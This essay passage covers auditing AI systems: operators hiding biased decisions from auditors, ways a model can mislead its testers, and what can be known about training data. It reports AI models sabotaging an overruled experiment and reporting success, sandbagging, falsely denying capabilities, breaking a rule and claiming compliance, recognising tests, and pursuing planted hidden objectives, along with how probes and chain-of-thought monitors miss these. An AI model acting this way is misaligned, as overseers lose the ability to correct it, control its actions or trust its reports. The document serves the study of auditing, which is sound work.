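
Heavy discrimination is also easier to find than slight discrimination. Suppose a bank approves 50 per cent of applicants in a favoured group and 40 per cent in another group with the same legitimate features. The second rate is four-fifths of the first, the ratio below which a rule of thumb used by American employment regulators suggests discrimination. If everyone approved in the second group would also have been approved in the first, the chance that a matched pair is incoherent is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.1, and an investigator would need only 44 pairs. The cases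 she misses will mostly involve small effects, although 0.27 per cent of a million decisions is still 2,700 people.

### Operators that know who is asking

All these calculations assume that the decisions are genuine and only the reasons are false. An operator that can recognise an investigator may change the decisions too.

According to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), Japanese regulators in 2024 were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company was dealing with fraudulent advertising. Internal documents show that Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The aim, according to one document, was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and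 journalists". Within a few months, the searches were finding almost no such ads. Meta later added the tactic to a playbook for other countries, including the United States and India.

Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesman pointed out that the staff removed the ads from the platforms as well as the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. That is true of the deleted ads, but the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the ads, and the sample was no longer representative. The regulators could not have learned this from more searches of the same kind. In December 2026, the EU's top regulator called on Meta to overhaul its handling of scam ads or risk a large fine, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

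An operator may need to change very few answers to pass a formal audit. Suppose an auditor compares the approval rates of two groups and allows a gap of at most ε. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the operator must change at least (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true gap and n is the number of cases in the smaller group in the auditor's sample. In a sample of 400 split equally, an operator whose gap exceeds the limit by one percentage point must change at least two answers.

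*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot, Le Merrer, Trédan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an auditor could defend herself by collecting cases for which she already knows the right answer. If the operator's answers are wrong more often than an honest model's should be, she suspects tampering. She has to keep these cases secret. The researchers prove that an operator that knows what she expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset gives her no protection.

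Operators may be able to hide unequal treatment even when the audit data is secret. In simulations with American census records and photographs of celebrities, they could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Enlarging the audit from 100 cases to as many as 5,000 eliminated the hidden gap in only one of four settings, where the model had to detect whether a celebrity was smiling. Models that haven't been manipulated rarely get that wrong, so false answers stand out. Credit risk is harder to judge, as the German Credit networks' 77 per cent suggests, so a dishonest bank could pass off many of its false answers as ordinary mistakes.

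Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the sample from the operator. The auditor and the operator first agree on a large set of cases. The operator answers all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then fetches the answers to a random sample using private information retrieval, which prevents the operator from learning which ones were chosen. To be confident of passing, a dishonest operator has to falsify answers throughout the larger set.

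This makes the operator more likely to alter one of the auditor's *canaries*, cases whose true answers she has already obtained, for example by submitting them earlier as an ordinary customer. One altered canary is enough to expose the operator. The researchers calculated the effect for COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest. To hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups, an operator would have to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new method. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the operator rises from 68 to 90 per cent.

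The method works much worse when one group is small. In one set of Twitter posts, the smaller language group made up 8 per cent of the cases and the gap was under one point. With 50 canaries, the auditor had less than a 3 per cent chance of detecting falsified answers, even with the sample hidden. The operator also knows the larger set, so it can falsify answers throughout that set and hope to miss the canaries. Godinot and colleagues call their system a proof of concept.

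An operator can also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much this could widen the gap between two groups if the new model must agree with the old one on every case the auditor saw. Let N be the number of decisions the operator could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of cases in the audit, and s the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the operator can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s.

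For example, a bank might have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approve half of each. It could create a gap in approval rates by approving the 500 men it refused and refusing the 500 women it approved, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor checks the 400 cases that constrain the bank most, the bank can still create a gap of (1,000 − 400)/1,000, or 60 percentage points.

Few real banks would do this, because it means refusing good customers and lending to bad ones. The calculation assumes a company that wants the widest possible gap and has unlimited computing power. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary types of model, the gaps were smaller. Larger audits reduced them further but did not eliminate them. An auditor can respond by testing again without warning, or by demanding proof that the model she tested is the one in use.

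### What an auditor gains by going inside

Le Merrer and Trédan's result concerns people who can only send queries. In an interview for *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* (Kayser-Bril, 2019), the two researchers said that at least some checks should take place on the operator's premises. They compared this to food hygiene, where inspectors go into the kitchen and measure the temperature of the fridge because they can't judge a restaurant from the dishes it serves.

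An auditor with a copy of one of the German Credit networks could run every swap on her own computer. The operator could not limit the number of queries or see which cases she was testing. She could also check in the code whether age was an input.

Casper and colleagues argue for such access in general. They say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system unless the auditor makes further assumptions. Auditors also can't use queries to test a system's parts separately, so they may not know whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

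Access to a model's internals gives auditors different kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be adjusting its answers to please its users. An auditor with only queries can collect conversations and look for signs of flattery. With access to the internals, she can also test whether the model's internal activity reveals if a user has described herself as conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. A similar test on a loan model could help detect the stand-ins that incoherent pairs miss. If nothing in the model's activity reveals an applicant's ethnicity, the model is probably not using postcode as a substitute for it. Finding such information would prove less, since a model can hold information it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these methods are still imperfect.

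An auditor can learn from a developer's own test results which faults the developer already knew about and where it hasn't looked. Internal documents also revealed what Meta's staff were doing with the Ad Library.

Companies have resisted giving such access. In 2021, while the EU was drafting its AI law, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They take the risk of leaks more seriously, since a stolen model could seriously harm its developer and might help criminals. They suggest auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors could also be bound by confidentiality rules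 like those in finance.

If the operator is the suspect and the first of these arrangements runs the analysis on the operator's servers, the auditor again receives only what those servers send back. She then needs independent assurance that the analysis was run on the right model. A secure room has a similar problem if the operator chooses which model to put in it. Even with the right model, she would miss some faults, such as the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues showed to be possible.

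The bouncer problem therefore supports the third premise of the impossibility argument, that a successful deception looks the same as honesty, only when an investigator has a single explanation and no other access. If she can send many queries and the answers are genuine, she can calculate how likely a lie is to go undetected. If the operator knows which queries are hers, the second premise applies almost in full, because she sees only what the operator chooses to show her. She then needs evidence from elsewhere, such as answers given to ordinary customers, the model itself or the company's internal documents. Because what an audit can detect depends so heavily on access, Casper and colleagues would require every audit to disclose what access the auditor had.

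## What a model can hide from those who test it

An operator can give an auditor full access and still mislead her without meaning to. For example, a bank might believe and pass on its AI agent's false report that it had verified an applicant's income. The bank's engineers then need to uncover what the agent actually did as much as the auditor does.

A model might mislead its testers in several ways, each requiring different evidence to prove. The simplest is a false statement like that one. An auditor can establish from the log whether the statement is false, but not whether the agent had access to the truth. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that earlier tests of lie detectors often confused deception with ignorance. Both mislead the auditor, but an engineer would fix them differently.

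The agent may also reason its way to a convenient conclusion. Suppose the file contains a note that the branch manager would like this loan approved. The agent approves it and writes two pages about the applicant's steady income. To show that the note mattered, an investigator has to run the same application with and without it. If the decision changes and the reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path, P → C → A, in which the prompt P influences the answer A only through the chain of thought C.

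Deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging*, is harder to prove because the investigator must show that the model could have done better. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that hides one by failing on purpose may go into use with too few safeguards. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the whole transcript, judges that the error was deliberate.

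*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a different check from forensic psychology, where psychologists use it on people who may be faking an impairment. Someone guessing at 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would be suspicious, because guessing produces one less than once in a thousand attempts, and avoiding the right answers so reliably takes knowledge of them. But the check catches only crude sandbagging. Small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, and a model that imitates a weaker one will score well above chance.

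Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. To show this, an investigator has to compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. She also needs a way to vary only whether the model recognises the test, since tests differ from ordinary use in other ways too.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out what a model did is to ask it, and sometimes its answer is enough. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in simulated workplaces and looked for misconduct. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional AI project. It objected to an experiment, but the project leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly swapped a file so that the experiment would have no effect, and reported that the run had completed successfully. When the leader asked whether the run had used the approved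 file and whether the summary had left out any changes, Gemini admitted the swap. It later wrote that her questions had left it "no room to lie by omission".

A vaguer question might not have worked. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, and in another 8 it interfered but told the team. One other model interfered covertly, in 1 of 20 runs, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs combined. Nobody had trained Gemini to do this, so the case is more informative than one with a planted fault. But the researchers were searching for scenarios that produce failures, so the counts don't show how often a model would do this in a real job.

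Models also make false denials. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a 2025 study in which the company's Claude models sometimes claimed to be unable to do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform, instead of refusing. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. At first the models often confessed when asked, but they did so much less after the researchers trained them not to.

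A model can also confess to faults it does not have, so confessions need checking as much as denials do. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often made such false confessions, which misled the investigation.

### Reading the chain of thought

Experimenters usually check whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint has changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

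In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of those that invited them to flatter the user by agreeing.

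These percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Final answers reveal much less than chains of thought. Using a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two for each model and finds that they differed in whether they acknowledged the hint in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases. The rate was 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. An operator that shows investigators only the answers therefore withholds much of the evidence, even though the chain of thought is also incomplete.

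An incomplete chain of thought can still reveal a deceptive plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that current models have to write long chains of thought to carry out a complicated deceptive plan. Before swapping the file, Gemini wrote in its chain of thought that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly".

That argument dates from November 2025, and it may not hold for much longer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways chains of thought could stop being informative, including training that puts pressure on them and designs that let a model reason without words. As one warning sign, Young cites Chen and colleagues' finding that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

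By September 2026, the concern had extended to a particular model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune report that its architecture had alarmed safety experts, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a post titled "Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought". An innocent-looking transcript is weaker evidence when a model can do more without writing anything down.

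### Watching a model that may recognise a test

A model's behaviour is usually better evidence than its statements, but less so if the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of ordinary use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

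The measurement is sensitive to the method used. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08. Which model had written the ordinary transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Li and colleagues also measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model with that ability may not use it unprompted, or may behave the same when it does.

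Some models say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion 20 per cent of the time early in its training and 80 per cent later. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model voiced suspicion so often that the tests were unreliable. Financial auditors must likewise decline to give an opinion when they lack enough evidence.

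It is harder to show that suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. Gemini's output expressed suspicion of a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage simulation. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to show anything with so few runs. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test while leaving the test unchanged. Li and colleagues cite several in which this changed how safely the model behaved.

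### Inspecting activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. An investigator who has the model's weights can record these even when the model writes nothing about what they represent.

The simplest tool for reading them is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Probes for deception are less dependable. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes research in which they misclassified negated sentences as lies, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that they work differently across models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception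 to another.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares probes to interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because lying makes people more stressed. A probe needs lying to have some similarly regular effect inside a model, and nobody can assume that it does.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a language model's activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

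The researchers work at Anthropic and used this tool on the company's own models. In one training task, the instructions forbade Claude Mythos Preview from using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The model wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader.

The tool can also provide evidence that a model did not plan to deceive. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would have assumed that the calculator agreed. The tool's descriptions referred to deception only as the model wrote the answer, and a separate method indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed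 the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16 per cent of runs of a coding test for destructive behaviour, although the model's output never expressed suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with customers.

Nobody can check such figures against the truth, because there is no independent record of what the model recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested the measure by rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. As expected, signs of awareness fell or stayed level in every one. But the measure can miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less than the model voiced openly. The descriptions also contain invented details at a substantial rate, so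 the researchers treat them as leads to confirm by other means.

In one such case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested a fixation on the user's supposed native language. The researchers followed this lead to the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Without a record of the training data, they would have had only a plausible theory.

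### The search for a planted objective

The best-known trial of all these methods is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the researchers planted it by first training the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. These included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model then put chocolate in recipes and asked users for tips. To win, a team had to find the single motive behind such oddities,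 which was to do whatever reward models were known to overrate.

Three of the four teams succeeded. They searched the training data, examined the model's internals and used unusual prompts to bring out what was hidden. The fourth team failed. It could only query the model, as a customer would, and had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

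In later work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task "crucially relied" on access to the data. Even the tools for examining the model's internals seem to have depended on it. The main one was the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept. AI agents that repeated the exercise could succeed with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data, so the tool may have been little more than an elaborate way to search for those documents.

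Unlike human teams, which can attempt such a puzzle only once, AI agents can start afresh many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. The company warns that the agents may do worse elsewhere because it had also used this exercise to develop them.

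When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own replay, agents did better if they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, than if they could search all the training data. Agents with access to all of it looked mainly in the later data, where they expected to find the cause. Agents without any training data seldom succeeded. Anthropic gives their success rate as 12 to 15 per cent with the tool that translates activations, and under 3 per cent without it.

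### Harder and easier targets

We can learn little about other hidden objectives from testing a single planted one, so Sheshadri and colleagues built many models. They had an AI agent investigate each one and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and they counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent of the time with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote varied passages for the tested model to continue.

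That tool doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it outperformed every tool that does. This counts against the view that auditors should look inside the model, though the agent was partly responsible for the result. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

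In one hidden behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed this. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

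The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. An unsound model in the hardest group would therefore pass with a probability *q* of about 0.78. Even if sound models always passed, which this experiment did not test, a clean result would raise an auditor's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.75.

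Auditors have done better against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours.

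The automated auditor on its own caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two failed to pick it out from thousands of transcripts, many of which showed lesser faults. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear defeat for the testers in an exercise led by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password made it possible to confirm that these two models had the ability they were hiding. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

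The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, including a padded copy of a small model that they already had as a trustworthy point of comparison. The only model they declared fit for use, Cedar, was sandbagging. It imitated a weaker model so well that its mistakes looked natural. The probes did flag Cedar, but the auditors had too little confidence in them, and double negatives triggered the probes in other models.

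The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test raised its scores sharply and revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagger, but the same method later raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed. Training also improved a harmless model's score by 10 points, so the auditors continued to suspect it. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

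This kind of training may be more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It restored both sandbagging models to full performance, so a developer could use it to learn what a model can do without first proving that the model was holding back.

### From planted faults to real ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know the right answer when they score an audit, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that investigators can interpret. A fault that emerges from ordinary training could be more diffuse, and there may be no incriminating documents behind it. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning, and they may be better at recognising tests if the trend that Li and colleagues found continues.

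Some differences make the investigator's job easier. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to work out such a strategy might write it down, as Gemini did. Researchers detected Gemini's sabotage and the false declaration about macros, though nobody had planted either. But they can't calculate a miss rate from such cases, because nobody knows how many similar ones went unnoticed. Much of this evidence also comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and outsiders depend on the company to publish the failures as well as the successes.

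The miss rates measured on planted faults are therefore a poor guide to stronger models, so auditors have more reason to rely on evidence the model did not produce. In the search for the planted objective, that evidence was mainly the training data, which belongs to the operator.

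## What can be known about training data

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data the way the auditors who found the planted objective did, because the developers of leading models keep most of their data secret. A novelist who suspects that a chatbot was trained on her books, for example, usually has no data to search.

Asking whether the training data is transparent combines several questions. The novelist may want to know which sources the developer used, what right it had to use them, how it filtered and labelled the text, whether it included her novel, and whether the novel influenced a particular answer. The obstacles to answering these questions differ.

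A developer generally knows where its training data came from, since someone had to buy it, download it or collect it with a *crawler*, a program that copies web pages. It also generally knows how the data was filtered, because its source code records the filtering. Its reasons for keeping this information secret are mostly commercial, since rivals could imitate its choices and copyright owners could sue. Labelling is less clear, because the people who rate and correct a model's answers often work for contractors, and the developer may not know how those contractors treat them.

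Whether developers have the right to use their training data is a legal question, and sometimes nobody knows the answer. A website may carry text posted without its author's consent, and courts are still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

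The developer could search its files to check whether the novel was included, and could even let authors check through a web page that returns yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this *membership access* and find that no current policy requires it, although it is the least an author would need. Providing it would be costly and might expose trade secrets, and a search for exact wording would miss a translation or a paraphrase. The last question, which data produced a given answer, is hard even for a developer with access to everything.

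### Datasheets and licences

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its properties. The maker of a dataset would answer standard questions about its purpose, its contents, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, which uses it suits, and who maintains it. The bank's auditor might learn from a good datasheet that the records of past borrowers leave out everyone the bank refused, so the model was trained without data on how those people would have repaid.

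Many developers don't write such documents. A study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that only 44.2 per cent of models there had a model card, the equivalent document for a model (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

Existing documentation is often wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. They traced each dataset back to its creators and compared the original terms with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70 per cent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. Even after much manual work, the auditors could not find a licence for about 30 per cent of the datasets. A developer that honestly reports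 its rights as listed on a hosting site could therefore be wrong about many of them.

People usually fill in datasheets by hand, after the fact. To avoid this, software can create a *lineage record* by noting each dataset and processing step during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that does this and produces a "bill of materials" for the finished model, like the parts list for a machine. The record includes a hash of each file, so an auditor can check whether a dataset she receives is the one the platform used. The record doesn't show whether a dataset's licence was valid, and if the developer runs the platform, she has to trust that the developer hasn't tampered with it.

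### A model with public data

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models along with the weights and the code. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of the models and shows within seconds where the same wording occurs in the training data.

For the largest model at the time, that meant searching 4.6 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The search is fast because the institute prepares an index beforehand. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the tool can find a phrase by halving the remaining range at each step. About 43 steps are enough to narrow 4.6 trillion positions to one. The tool looks for the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the more distinctive ones, and displays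 documents that contain them.

Developers of secret models therefore can't claim that their datasets are too large to search. They may have a better legal reason not to publish the data, since that would mean republishing other people's work, but this doesn't justify refusing to search it on someone's behalf.

A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model got it from the matched document. Many other pages might contain the same sentence, so removing the matched one might change nothing. The model could also have composed the sentence itself. Shen and colleagues describe experiments in which language models reproduced passages exactly, although not even short fragments of them were in the training data. The models had pieced the passages together from similar text.

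A document can also influence a model's answer without sharing any wording with it. The novelist's plot, for example, may have shaped a story that repeats no phrase from her book. *Influence functions*, which Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied in 2023 to models of up to 52 billion weights, estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document counted slightly more in training. These estimates are approximate. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changes, but almost nobody can afford to retrain a large model to test one novel. Similarly, the faulty translations found in the training data of the model that answered English questions in Russian are a very plausible cause, but finding them does not show that the fault would disappear without them.

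### Testing for a text without the developer's help

An outsider who can't search the training data can still test the model for signs that a passage was in it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to new text. In *membership inference*, the outsider measures the probability that the model assigns to each word of the passage. Some versions use only the least likely words, because a model that assigns a high probability to an unusual word was probably trained on the passage.

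Tests for whether a document was in a model's training data work poorly on large language models. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and found that most did barely better than guessing. A large model may be trained on each document only once or twice, and much of its training text resembles the rest.

A more basic problem is that an investigator can't tell how reliable the test is. If the model predicts a novel's text suspiciously well, she needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a novel that was not in the training data. She could try the test on novels published after the model's training ended, but these mention newer events and use newer slang, so the test may be detecting their date instead. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that this had happened in several published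 evaluations, by building classifiers that outperformed the membership tests without using the model.

To prove that a model was trained on her book, an author would need to compare it with a model that is identical except that it wasn't trained on the book, and only the developer could make one. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued that membership tests therefore can't serve as proof, whatever accuracy their inventors report. I see no way round this for a book that is already published.

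An author can prepare a test of whether a model has been trained on her web page before she publishes it. She generates a thousand random strings of characters, picks one at random to hide in the page as a *canary*, and keeps the other 999 private. Later she measures how predictable each string is to the model. If the model wasn't trained on her page, the chance that the published string ranks as the most predictable is exactly one in a thousand. She knows this false-positive rate because she made the comparison group herself. To prove that she didn't choose the string afterwards, she can deposit a hash of the whole list with a third party in advance.

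But the test misses a great deal. Johnny Wei and colleagues developed a test of this type and tried it on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect random strings only if the strings had occurred at least 90 times in the training data. A developer can also filter out strings that look like gibberish, and the test requires word probabilities, which many interfaces don't supply.

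### Extraction and lawsuits

A model sometimes reproduces text from its training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually produced other text, including people's contact details, and for about 200 dollars in fees the researchers collected more than 10,000 passages that matched existing web text word for word. A long and distinctive passage is good evidence that the text was in the training data, since a model is very unlikely to compose it by chance. But it doesn't show which copy the developer used. A page of a novel could have come from the publisher, a pirate library or a review that quoted it.

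Failure to extract a book from a model is very little evidence that the book was absent from its training data. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. Famous books are quoted thousands of times on the web, so this method gives weaker evidence to obscure novelists, who also have less money for lawyers.

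Courts can order companies to disclose information about training data that researchers otherwise have to infer. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, the judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars, and the settlement included a searchable list of about half a million works. The list gave those authors something close to membership access, although it covered what the company had downloaded, which is not necessarily what it trained on.

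Inspecting training data through a lawsuit has limits. Shen and colleagues discuss a lawsuit against OpenAI in which the court let copyright owners inspect the training data. They warn that a search for exact strings may miss text that the developer has altered, and that developers could deliberately evade a rule based on matching strings. People without a lawsuit learn less. Researchers at two Californian universities sent formal requests for their personal data to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that none of the replies addressed the question about training data.

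### Proving what a model learned from

All these methods look for traces of one text. A developer accused of using pirated books wants to prove instead that it used nothing beyond its declared data. In most proposals for such a proof, the developer first commits to a dataset by publishing a hash of it before training. It then has to show that training on this dataset alone produced the weights.

An auditor can check a developer's account of its training data by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training between them on the declared data, and checks that she arrives at nearly the same weights. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set out a scheme of this kind for large models in 2023. The number of intervals she needs to rerun depends on how many contain undeclared text.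 If there are 1,000 intervals and 100 of them contain it, the chance that *k* random checks all miss is about 0.9^k, so 29 checks give her a 95 per cent chance of catching it, for roughly 3 per cent of the original computation. But a single novel fits into one interval, and the same 29 checks would have only a 2.9 per cent chance of catching it.

She must also allow for small differences in rounding between one computer and another, and a cheat can try to hide inside that allowance.

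A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids the sampling and lets the developer prove mathematically to the auditor that every step followed the rules, without revealing the data or anything else the steps contained. The proof is quick to check but extremely slow to produce. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. A run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years at that speed, and large language models have many thousands of times more weights. Faster systems will come, but proving the training of models that large will require much greater speed.

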